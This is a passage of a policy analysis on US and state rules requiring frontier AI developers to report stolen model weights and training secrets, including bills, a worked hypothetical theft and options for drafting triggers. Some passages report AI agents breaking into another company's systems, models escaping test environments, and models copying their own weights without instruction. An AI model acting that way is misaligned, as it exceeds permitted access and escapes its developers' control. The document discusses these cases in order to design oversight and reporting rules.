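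The statement cites no law that would make this a mandate, although officials called it one. It sets no deadline beyond "immediately" and names no office to receive reports. Curi and colleagues point out that it also leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. It refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the accord, which is voluntary. An agency generally can't fine a company for breaking a duty that neither Congress nor a formal regulation has created, so a developer that stayed silent would probably have a good defense in court.

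The government might still punish a developer for staying silent. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for misleading the public, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Earlier in the year, the government cut Anthropic off from federal work after a contract dispute, which shows how much pressure it can apply without a reporting law. But it can punish silence only if it learns of the incident some other way, and it may never learn of a quiet theft.

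It is unclear whether the statement covers theft. Stealing a model's weights is an incident "involving" that model in the ordinary sense, so a cautious developer could reasonably report it. But the rest of the statement is about models that misuse other people's systems. It tells companies to work with the affected systems and to help any Americans who were harmed. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, took it to cover "rogue behavior" involving the companies' products. Theft of a training recipe fits the wording even less well, since it may not involve any existing model.

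### What followed the demand

A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. "Breaches" and "hacks" could include attacks on a developer, so the process might cover more than the statement does. The task force has a 120-day deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If the 120 days started at that meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027.

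The first written guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is narrower. NIST, NSA and CISA published it on October 16. One of its ten practices is to notify the government, but the agencies described all ten as voluntary, a week after the White House had called notification mandatory.

The guidance is also specific to incidents in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions directed by an "adversarial source" don't count as uninstructed. The definition therefore excludes cases in which a person copies model weights, or even tricks the developer's own agent into sending them out. It would include a model that copied its own weights out of the company without being told to.

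To encourage reporting, the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. The request does not bind the agencies, and it does not protect companies from shareholders or state attorneys general.

On December 3 the Justice Department gave the accord some indirect weight in a nine-page memo. The department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, but it cited the accord and told companies to have rigorous internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors already investigating a company might therefore count weak controls against it. A company that was only the victim of a theft would rarely be under investigation.

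For now, companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The federal government came closer to a binding duty in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed mandatory reports from leading AI developers and cloud providers. GRIP's *AI and cloud computing firms to be required to file cyber protection* describes the aim as learning how companies protect the technology from misuse by foreign adversaries. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations would have reported every quarter and answered the bureau's questions about who held a model's weights and what physical and digital security protected them.

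Such reports could have shown the bureau which developers had weak security before anyone stole anything. But a theft would not itself have triggered a report, so a developer whose weights were stolen early in a quarter might not have reported it for months. The security questions also focused on weights and the integrity of training rather than on keeping training methods secret.

The proposal depended on an executive order by President Biden. That order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau does not appear to have finished the rule. The task force's 2026 statement does not invoke the 1950 law, though doing so might have given its demand a firmer basis.

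### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act (GAAIA) in June 2026 as a discussion draft for comment, without introducing it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives its length as 269 pages. The draft would have given frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation.

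GAAIA's sponsors later changed two of its provisions. The first covered companies based on revenue, so a well-funded startup with no sales could have trained a frontier model without having to file a report. The second would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They cut the deadline to 72 hours and removed the revenue test for incident reports.

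Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a shorter bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which deals only with reporting. The table compares the two bills.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that the Commerce Department designates because their models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety | Any company that has begun training a model above 10^26 operations |
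| Deadline | 7 days, or less if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 72 hours, plus a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Does stolen weights alone trigger a report? | Yes, and so do credible attempts | Yes, and so does any unauthorized access |
| Design secrets | Not named, but the department could add them | Not named |
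| Report goes to | Secretary of Commerce | A new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State frontier AI laws | Left in place | Overridden on incident reporting |
| Introduced | June 25, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |

### Stolen weights under the two bills

The FRONTIER Act lists nearly the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53, but it covers a theft of model weights even if no one is killed or injured. This also fixes the 24-hour rule, which in California can't apply to a theft until someone has been hurt.

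The wording probably goes too far in covering any unauthorized access to weights, even by an engineer who opens the wrong folder. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also covered this.

Moran's bill only partly filters out trivial events. It covers attempted thefts if the developer "reasonably assesses" that they had a credible prospect of success. That condition appears to apply only to attempts, so the engineer's mistake might be reportable under this bill too. The bill also covers near misses, in which a serious incident was likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it. Reports of near misses could help the department warn other developers about a method of attack before it works.

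Both bills could fail to cover the theft of some valuable model weights. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a copy stolen before training passed that threshold might not qualify as a frontier model, even though the company would already be a frontier developer. Under Moran's bill, coverage of such copies would depend on how the department designated models.

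The FRONTIER Act would also let the under secretary raise its threshold but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. This matters because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given performance continued to halve every eight months, in two years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the computation. The developer would not have to report the theft of the new model unless the thief also took a larger one that met the threshold.

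### Could either bill reach design secrets?

The FRONTIER Act defines a model weight as narrowly as SB 53 does. The under secretary could require more information in each report, but does not appear to have the power under the bill to add new kinds of reportable incident.

Moran's bill gives supporters of a broad duty a stronger argument, because its definition of weights includes "other internal artifacts" of a model that are sufficient to substantially reproduce it. A complete training recipe might let a rival with the data and chips reproduce a model. But a recipe is a set of instructions for making a model, so counting it as an internal artifact of the model requires a loose reading of the phrase.

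A better route is the bill's final category, which lets the Secretary of Commerce add any other incident "relating to serious harm" to national security or public safety. The secretary could require developers to report stolen training methods without new legislation. This would take a formal rulemaking, and a later secretary could reverse the rule. The incident must also relate to a model the department has designated, so a developer could argue that the theft of training methods for a model it had not yet built didn't qualify.

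Neither bill, as written, would have required OpenAI to report the 2023 intrusion into its discussion forum.

### Confidentiality and penalties

Moran's bill would protect reports more strongly. They would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and submitting a report would not waive trade-secret protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, except to enforce the reporting duty. The government could still act on the same facts if it obtained them independently.

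It would also require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that reveals an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

The FRONTIER Act would limit access to reports to officials who need to know, and Congress and the president would get a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. The Act's reporting section has no express exemption from freedom-of-information requests, although the general exemption for trade secrets would probably cover much of a report. The section also doesn't prevent the government from using a report against the company that filed it.

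Both bills would impose daily penalties, so a developer that hid a theft of weights for a year could owe up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act and $730 million under Moran's bill, compared with $1 million in California.

Someone would first have to discover the theft, though. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department inspect records and issue subpoenas. The FRONTIER Act relies more on annual outside audits of large developers, which would give auditors access to company records and staff. An auditor checking how a developer responds to incidents could find one it had not reported.

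### Effect on state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although it is unclear whether "new" obligations would include laws already in force. The Act would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include the breach-notification laws.

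For anyone who wants more disclosure, this exchange would be good for stolen weights, because the federal trigger is much broader than the state ones. It could be bad for stolen design secrets, because the act would not require reports of such thefts and might prevent states from requiring them.

### Where the bills stand

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Subramanyam also wanted to add language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

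Moran's bill does not appear to have advanced since its introduction, which PYMNTS covered in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Arguments over a federal duty

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) makes a case for incident reporting that does not depend on believing AI companies' warnings about their models. Thallam does not know whether Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model were true or clever marketing, and thinks the answer matters little for safety. In Thallam's view, the recent escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Congress could plausibly respond with an incident-reporting regime.

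The argument also applies well to theft, since many thieves exploit ordinary weaknesses too, such as exposed passwords. A report that identified the weakness could help other developers fix the same one. But if the right standards already exist, Congress could require developers to follow them. Reporting would then supplement those rules by helping to show whether developers had complied.

Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Neither bill would quite provide one, because the detailed reports would stay inside government. That may be unavoidable when design secrets are stolen, because publishing the details could add to the damage.

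The administration's main objection is to regulation in general. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic's conduct before the October statement gives this position some support. It discovered the incidents in late September and reported the visa applications to the State Department on October 8, although it had no clear legal duty to report them. But a company has more reason to come forward when the evidence might be found in a government agency's own records, which was not the case for OpenAI in 2023.

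In the Washington Examiner, industry critics of the GAAIA draft complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" and of having to share data. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act respond to the industry by promising a single national standard. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, contrasted the bill's uniform rules with fifty different sets of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reported Obernolte's argument that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

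Much of this dispute is about audits and state law, which Moran's bill doesn't address. That might make the bill easier to pass, but it also gives companies less reason to support it, because they would have to report to the Commerce Department and still comply with three state laws.

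## One theft taken through every rule

In this invented case, an intruder uses a stolen login to open a folder at a frontier developer on Thursday, April 1, 2027. The login belongs to an outside engineer working on contract. The folder holds the training recipe and 40 pages of experiment notes for an unreleased model. The company finds out on Monday, April 12. The intruder did not reach any model weights, personal data or government files. The logs record that someone opened the documents, but not whether anyone copied them.

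Suppose this happens to four developers, all large companies that sell their models in the United States and Europe:

- a private developer with no defense contract, which has not signed the EU's code of practice
- a listed developer, which decides on Monday, April 19, that the theft is material
- a developer with a defense contract that includes the Pentagon's reporting clause
- a developer that has signed the EU code

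A real company can be several of these at once. Google, for example, belongs to a listed company, has signed the code, and has an agreement to work on the Pentagon's classified systems.

The answers below assume the rules of early December 2026, plus the New York and Illinois frontier AI laws, which take effect on January 1. Some of these answers could change by April. The White House may have approved the CIRCIA rule by then, which Mascellino found was still pending in November. The Super Intelligence Force may also have a reporting process, since the 120-day deadline that Stan reported will probably pass in February.

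### Who has to report

| Rule | Developers it could bind | Report required? | Deadline | Who learns of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breach-notification laws and the GDPR | All four | No, because no personal data was exposed | None | Nobody |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Listed | Yes | Friday, April 23 | Investors and the public |
| CIRCIA | All four | Not until the rule takes effect; probably yes under the 2024 proposal | Thursday, April 15, if in force | CISA, in confidence |
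| Defense contract clause | Defense contractor | No, unless the same system held covered defense information | April 15, if it did | Defense Department, in confidence |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | All four | No, because the thief took no weights and nobody was hurt | None | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Signatory | Probably not | Saturday, April 17, on the broadest reading | AI Office, in confidence |
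| White House demand of October 2026 | All four | Unclear, and not legally binding | "Immediately" | Federal officials |

The private developer can legally keep the theft to itself, as OpenAI did in 2023. But if the CIRCIA rule is in force as CISA proposed it, the developer will probably have to report the theft by April 15, unless it can show that losing so few pages is not a "substantial" loss.

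The developer could also report to CISA voluntarily. Mascellino notes that a federal program for protecting critical infrastructure information can shield such reports from disclosure. On CISA's new form, the developer would give the type of attack and describe the intruder's actions in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. It could therefore explain how the thief got in without describing the recipe.

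The listed developer must disclose within four business days of deciding, on April 19, that the incident is material. This applies even without proof of copying, because the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers an intrusion that only jeopardizes confidential information. Taking a week to decide seems defensible. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* says companies must assess materiality promptly, but the developer would need some of that week to work out what the recipe is worth to a competitor.

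The filing will be hard to write because the theft's main effect is a rival's model that may never appear. If the company learns more, it can amend the filing. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells data on SEC filings, gives the example of River Financial, which reported an incident on June 25, 2026, and amended its report three times over the next five weeks.

Any prediction of stronger competition could also expose the developer to a lawsuit if it turns out to be wrong. Explicit protection for companies' forward-looking statements about cyber incidents would help. The banking and securities associations that want to repeal Item 1.05 asked the SEC to at least add that protection and narrow the rule (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

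If the US Attorney General found that the filing would endanger national security, the developer could delay it until May 23, or until August 21 with every extension.

The defense contractor must report by April 15 if the system held any covered defense information, even though the intruder opened only the commercial recipe. If it reports on the deadline, it must keep copies of the affected systems for 90 days, until at least July 14. If the developer also has a security clearance for classified work, it may have to tell the FBI promptly, regardless of which system held the files, because an unknown intruder reading an unreleased model's recipe looks like "possible" espionage. The rule Starks described for other federal contractors would not apply, because it too depends on government information.

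The EU signatory probably has no duty to report, because its model was not involved in the intrusion and the code's wording on stolen weights is unlikely to cover a recipe. The act's exemption for unreleased models might apply too. A cautious company could still report by April 17.

### Two hundred staff records in the folder

If the folder also held a file with the names and unencrypted Social Security numbers of 200 employees, all four developers would have to notify people.

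The company must send a letter to employees who live in California by May 12, 30 days after the discovery. The missing logs don't excuse it from giving notice, because the law applies if the company reasonably believes that an unauthorized person acquired the data. It would have trouble ruling that out when a thief had the folder open. The California attorney general would not get a copy, since fewer than 500 Californians are involved. Some other states excuse notice when harm is unlikely, but that would be hard to argue about Social Security numbers.

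If the file listed staff in Europe, the developer would probably also have to report to a data protection authority by April 15. The GDPR covers unauthorized access even if nobody copied anything. Given the risk of identity theft, the developer might well have to tell those employees too.

The answers under the other rules stay much the same. The private developer now has to disclose the break-in, but only because of the staff file. Its letters can leave out the recipe, but 200 people would learn that an intruder had been in a research folder, and some would know what else was kept there.

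### The weights were copied

If the intruder also copied the model's weights, the reporting duties change most for the EU signatory. The code classifies weight exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer should report to the AI Office by April 17. If it files that day, its first update is due by May 15. Whether the act itself supports this duty is still in dispute.

The case for reporting under CIRCIA's proposed rule also gets stronger, because a weight file is large as well as sensitive. The listed developer could hardly justify taking until April 19 to decide the theft was material.

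The state frontier AI laws still don't require a report. But if the developer learned on Wednesday, September 1, that criminals had used the stolen model in an attack that injured someone, it would have to report to New York and Illinois by September 4 and to California by September 16, more than four months after it discovered the theft. If any imminent danger remained, the 24-hour rule would apply.

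A developer should also check whether its published safety framework commits it to reporting stolen weights, because the framework is binding in California. New York's framework requirement will also be in force by April 2027. Illinois's will not, because most of its law takes effect in 2027 but the framework and audit provisions start later, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

### The thief was an employee

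Suppose instead that the thief was a researcher whose job included reading the recipe. The missing logs now matter much more. Opening the folder is already unauthorized for an outsider, but the researcher does nothing wrong until they take the documents or pass them on, and the logs can't show whether that happened.

On April 12 the company might know only that a departing researcher opened 40 pages of notes. That alone would probably not require a report under any of these rules. If the company later finds the documents in the researcher's personal account, the theft would probably count under both the SEC's rule and CISA's proposal. The listed developer's deadline could therefore fall well after April 23.

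If the system held covered defense information, the defense clause would apply sooner, since suspected copying is enough. Plugging in a forbidden flash drive could be enough to trigger it. A cleared company might also have to report possible espionage to the FBI, even though the researcher had permission to open the files.

The EU signatory would still probably owe no report. The state frontier AI laws would not apply either, whoever the thief was.

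### The files were with a supplier

Many companies keep research documents on another company's servers. A theft from those servers would not change the listed developer's answer, but a listed supplier would have to decide for itself whether the theft was material.

Under CIRCIA's proposed rule, the lower threshold for attacks through a supplier would apply if the intruder broke into the supplier, but probably not if the intruder used the engineer's login to enter the developer's own account, because the supplier's security may never have failed.

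The defense contractor can't escape its duty by moving a restricted file to a supplier.

The supplier may also delay the developer's reports. Suppose the supplier discovers the intrusion on April 12 but doesn't tell the developer until April 26. Under CIRCIA's proposal, the developer's 72 hours would start when it reasonably believed there had been an incident, so its report would be due on April 29. California's breach law would make the supplier report exposed staff records to the developer, but not an exposed recipe. Unless another rule applies, the developer has to rely on its contract with the supplier for notice about the recipe. The contract should therefore require prompt notice of any access to research files, whether or not they contain personal data.

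### The calendar for a company under every rule

Deadlines are easiest to miss when several apply at once. In this example, a publicly traded developer has a defense contract and has signed the EU code. An intruder copies its model weights and opens a file on staff in California and Europe. The breached system also holds a restricted military document. The company decides on April 19 that the theft is material.

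| Date in 2027 | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 15 | Defense incident report | Defense Department |
| Thursday, April 15 | Personal data breach report | European data protection authority |
| Thursday, April 15 | CIRCIA report, if the rule is in force | CISA |
| Saturday, April 17 | First serious incident report | EU AI Office |
| Friday, April 23 | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors and the public |
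| Wednesday, May 12 | Breach letters | Employees in California |
| Saturday, May 15 | Update, if the first report went in on April 17 | EU AI Office |

The company would owe most of these reports within two weeks, but none of them would be under a state frontier AI law.

### Likely mistakes

With this many deadlines, a company can easily count from the wrong day. If it counts every deadline from April 19, it will file its defense report on April 22, a week late. Counting the SEC's four business days from April 12 is a less serious mistake, but it could push the company into filing before it has judged what the theft means.

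Dates like these tend to come out later. A regulator or a court can ask for the security team's messages, which will show who knew about the intrusion on April 12. The indictment in the Ding case made public when Google first noticed the uploads and when it found the rest.

Another likely mistake is to wait for proof of copying, which may never come. The thief could have photographed 40 pages on a screen or remembered the important parts of the recipe. Meanwhile, the evidence may disappear. act legal explains that the European Commission wants developers to keep records before anything goes wrong, because relevant information is often "easily lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice an incident. If the company does not preserve its logs on April 12, investigators may later find a gap that starts after the company knew about the intruder. The recipe might then turn up on a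 suspect's computer, and the company would have to explain why it had treated the intrusion as harmless.

When the suspect is an employee, the company may treat the theft as a personnel matter. A manager questions the researcher, gets a signed statement that they kept no copies, and closes the matter. Ding gave Google's investigator a similar statement in December 2023, and it was false. Unless someone tells the lawyers responsible for securities filings or defense contracts, nobody decides whether the company has to report. The personnel file will later show that the company suspected a theft weeks before its security team opened a case.

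A voluntary announcement also does not exempt a listed company from the mandatory filing. Suppose the company files under Item 8.01 on April 14 because of press rumors, and says it has not yet decided whether the theft is material. If it later decides that the theft is material, it still has to file under Item 1.05 within four business days, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance*. Here the deadline is April 23, as before. Upbound Group planned for this in a 2026 filing under Item 8.01, saying that its incidents were not material on the facts it had and that it would reassess if those changed, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*. Anyone can look up a company's Item 8.01 filing, so a missing Item 1.05 filing is easy to spot.

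Finally, a company may reassure people too soon. On April 13 it could truthfully announce that the intruder took no weights or customer data, and many readers would conclude that nothing valuable had been taken. Ten days later, the listed developer would have to tell investors about a material theft, and shareholders could cite both statements in a lawsuit.

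## Drafting a trigger for frontier developers

The private developer in that example could keep quiet about the theft of its training recipe because no rule in force requires companies to report stolen design secrets as such. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds a similar gap in companies' incident planning. Established practice covers data leaks but largely leaves out model theft, and companies lack clear ways to detect a theft, trace the thief or limit the damage.

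Lawmakers who want developers to report such thefts have to decide what material to cover, what must happen to it to trigger a report, and how sure the developer must be that it happened. These decisions affect each other. For example, if a rule covers only a developer's most valuable material, it can require reporting on weaker evidence of theft without producing many reports.

### Which weights to cover

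The state laws and the FRONTIER Act set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. Developers know roughly how much computation they have used, so they can tell at once whether such a rule applies. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as better methods let smaller models catch up with those above it.

Mitch and colleagues describe an alternative in SAFE-AI, a hypothetical federal security regime. A board would set the boundaries between three tiers of models, for example at 10^23 and 10^26 operations. Security requirements would be stricter for higher tiers, but every covered developer would have to report significant incidents, such as unauthorized access or exfiltration. That would cover the theft of a smaller but still dangerous model. It would also produce reports about many harmless models, since the middle tier would start at a thousandth of California's threshold.

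Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department decide which models the rule covers, giving particular weight to what they can do. The department could then include a small model that was unusually good at hacking. But a developer might not know whether the rule covered its newest model until the department had assessed it.

Whatever the threshold, the definition should include unreleased models and copies saved partway through training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that models used internally are high-value targets, although stealing one is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to release models safely.

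A compute threshold also determines which companies must report, so it can exclude a company that has valuable design secrets but hasn't yet started a large training run. For its heavier duties, the FRONTIER Act also counts what a company spends on AI development, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. A spending test for incident reports would cover a well-funded startup still preparing its first large run.

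### Whether to cover design secrets

The argument for covering design secrets is that they are valuable to thieves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that developers probably neglect the security of these secrets more than the security of model weights. A rule limited to weights would not address that neglect.

The case against is that many secrets don't stay secret for long. A rival may find the same method independently within weeks, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, because Chinese AI scientists are innovative. But Toner also named intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American developers' algorithmic secrets.

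These objections are good reasons to cover only the most valuable secrets, but weaker reasons to cover none, because some methods keep their value for years.

### A list, a value test or a register

The simplest definition lists unpublished architectures, training methods and settings, data mixtures, experiment results, and the code that implements them. A security team could check a stolen folder against this list within hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide many examples for the list, including ways to keep long training runs stable, number formats that save memory, and findings about how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data.

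A list can be too short and miss something like the hardware designs that Ding took from Google. It can also be too broad, because many documents at an AI company mention some unpublished setting or result, and most of them would be worth little to a thief.

The list should describe methods rather than file types, because a training recipe may exist at once as code, in a document and in its developers' memories. A rule about "source code" would miss the last two.

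A value test would leave out trivial secrets. One way to measure a method's value is the training cost it saves. Suppose a training run would cost C without the method, and the method makes training m times as efficient. The run then costs C/m, so the saving is:

C − C/m = C(1 − 1/m)

On a $500 million run, a method that doubles efficiency (m = 2) saves $250 million, and one that raises efficiency by 10% (m = 1.1) saves about $45 million. If the computation needed halves every eight months, the first method gives a lead of about eight months and the second a lead of about one month. A law could set the threshold between them, for example at $50 million.

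But small improvements add up. If a thief took ten methods with m = 1.1 and their effects multiplied, training would become about 2.6 times as efficient, saving about $307 million. The test should therefore count everything taken in the same incident together.

The formula undervalues cheap methods. The saving cannot exceed C, so a fine-tuning technique that costs $2 million to apply is worth at most $2 million by this measure, even if it could make a public model skilled at hacking. The number of pages stolen is no better a guide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between a secret's value and how hard it is to steal, and some of the most important ideas in the field are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

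The developer would also have to estimate m, and a low estimate would let it avoid reporting. Developers can measure m by training small models with and without the method, but the result may not hold for larger models.

With a register, the developer would make most decisions about what is reportable before any theft occurred. It would list its most valuable secrets and file the list with an agency. If a thief accessed anything on the list, the developer would have to report the incident and could not decide afterward that the stolen document was unimportant.

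A government file describing every developer's best methods would be an obvious target for spies. The RAND study proposes that companies protect their research internally by dividing it into compartments, each with a codeword that reveals nothing about the work. In its example, the team that works on the training process is ALPINE and the team that selects data is SUMMIT. A government register could reduce this risk by containing only codewords and dates, while the descriptions stayed at the company for an auditor to inspect.

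A developer could still leave secrets off the register to avoid reporting them later, and a new method might be in use for months before anyone added it. Not every developer has compartments. RAND introduces formal compartments at the third of its five security levels, where it expects security to start noticeably restricting how people work. The FRONTIER Act would not create a register of secrets, though it would create a public registry of large developers.

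Combining the list, the register and the value test would probably work best. The list would set the outer limits, the register would settle most cases quickly, and the value test would cover valuable secrets the developer had not registered.

### Why weights and secrets need different events

A rule could require a report only when the developer can prove copying, or also when someone had access and the developer can't rule out copying. The better choice depends on the size of the file.

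Suppose a thief can send data out of a company at 100 megabits per second. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A one-megabyte document, which is enough for a long training recipe, takes 0.08 seconds.

A company that watches its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a 22-hour transfer, or of finding it in the records later. It is very unlikely to notice one that takes less than a tenth of a second, and the thief may not even need to send a file.

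The difference is smaller on a faster connection. At 10 gigabits per second, the same model takes about 13 minutes to transfer. A thief could also send the weights out slowly over several months. But the model is still a million times larger than the document, so its theft should leave far more evidence.

RAND's example of a company without compartments shows how hard it can be to trace a document. An employee pastes a full training recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can see, and a colleague downloads it to a laptop. If an attacker later gets into any of those accounts, the company cannot find out how many copies exist. Stronger security can include marking each copy so that the company can trace a leaked one to its recipient, but this works only if the leaked copy turns up.

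If a rule required proof of copying, developers might be able to report most thefts of weights but could seldom report thefts of design secrets. Unauthorized access to design secrets should be enough to trigger a report, since anyone who has read a method has effectively taken it. The rule for weights can be narrower, and could require a report when someone copied them or had access that allowed copying, unless the developer's records rule copying out.

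An early proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), suggested that developers share safety information with governments, each other and independent experts. This would include complete reports on both unauthorized access to "model weights or other training infrastructure" and leaks of either by insiders or third parties. Because the proposal did not require anyone to have been hurt, it covered more thefts of weights than the state laws that followed.

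It did not list the theft of training methods as an incident. However, developers would have routinely described their training techniques to governments, so officials might already have known something about a method when it was stolen.

### Insiders, suppliers and models that copy themselves

Employees whose job includes reading the secret already have access to it, so for them the trigger should be moving the material somewhere the company has not approved, such as a personal account, or passing it to an outsider. Ding's uploads would meet this test. A researcher's move to a competitor would not trigger disclosure, even though the researcher will remember a lot, because otherwise developers would have to report almost every resignation.

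The trigger should exempt ordinary mistakes inside the company, such as an AI coding assistant showing one team's work to another or an engineer opening the wrong folder, because nothing has left the company.

A theft from a supplier should trigger disclosure just as a theft from the developer would, because the thief gets the same material. The rule should also require developers' contracts to oblige suppliers to notify them promptly of a theft.

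The rule should also cover a model copying its own weights, because the developer then loses control of them just as it would in a theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU code tells developers to guard against this risk.

Failed attempts by a model deserve more attention than failed attempts by people. Criminals constantly try to break into companies, and the government learns very little from one more phishing email. It is unusual for a model to try to copy itself without being told to, and the government can learn something about the model from the attempt. Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would make behavior suggesting such an attempt reportable if it happens outside a testing environment.

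It is harder to decide whether the trigger should cover near misses. An intruder who reached the server holding the weights but left before copying anything has exposed a weakness that other developers may share. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that near misses offer valuable lessons. The paper covers harm caused by AI, not attacks on AI companies, so its lessons apply here only by analogy.

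Wei and Heim found that systems for reporting near misses are usually voluntary, with widely varying results. Aviation's best-known system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but a railroad system modeled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and may be as reluctant to participate as the railroads were, which is an argument for making some near-miss reports mandatory.

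SAFE-AI offers a reasonable compromise. Developers would report significant incidents individually and summarize lesser ones, such as intrusion attempts and unusual activity, every quarter.

### Belief, proof and harm

Moran's bill requires a report once a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. Requiring reports only after confirmation would save officials from spending time on suspected thefts that turn out to be nothing. But confirming that weights were stolen may take months, and a developer may never be able to confirm the theft of a design secret.

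Reasonable belief is the better standard if the developer can correct its report later. The developer should not have to identify the thief before reporting. The bill requires the department to allow for incidents where the developer doesn't yet have all the facts. Wei and Heim also suggest a short first report for the most serious incidents, followed by the details.

"Reasonable belief" should apply to the value of the material as well as to the theft. A developer that finds a recorder in a meeting room may not know exactly what the device picked up. But if people usually discuss unreleased models there, the developer has good reason to believe the recording includes something valuable.

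A rule could also require disclosure only after someone has been hurt, as the state laws do for stolen weights. For design secrets, this would rule out nearly every report. Stealing them would probably help someone else's model improve sooner than expected, and a later injury would be hard to trace to the theft.

Arnold and Llerena argue that laws should require reports of the most worrying events, including model theft, even when no harm results. More generally, they would require developers to report information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and failures of safety or security would all qualify. They think a wide trigger is acceptable when the report is short, and would keep narrower triggers for more demanding disclosures.

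This principle would help an agency write detailed rules, but it is too open-ended for a company to apply during an emergency, because almost any security failure could change someone's understanding of the risks. Arnold and Llerena recognize that the details will need adjusting, and want agencies to have limited power to refine them as the agencies learn which events matter.

### What to leave out

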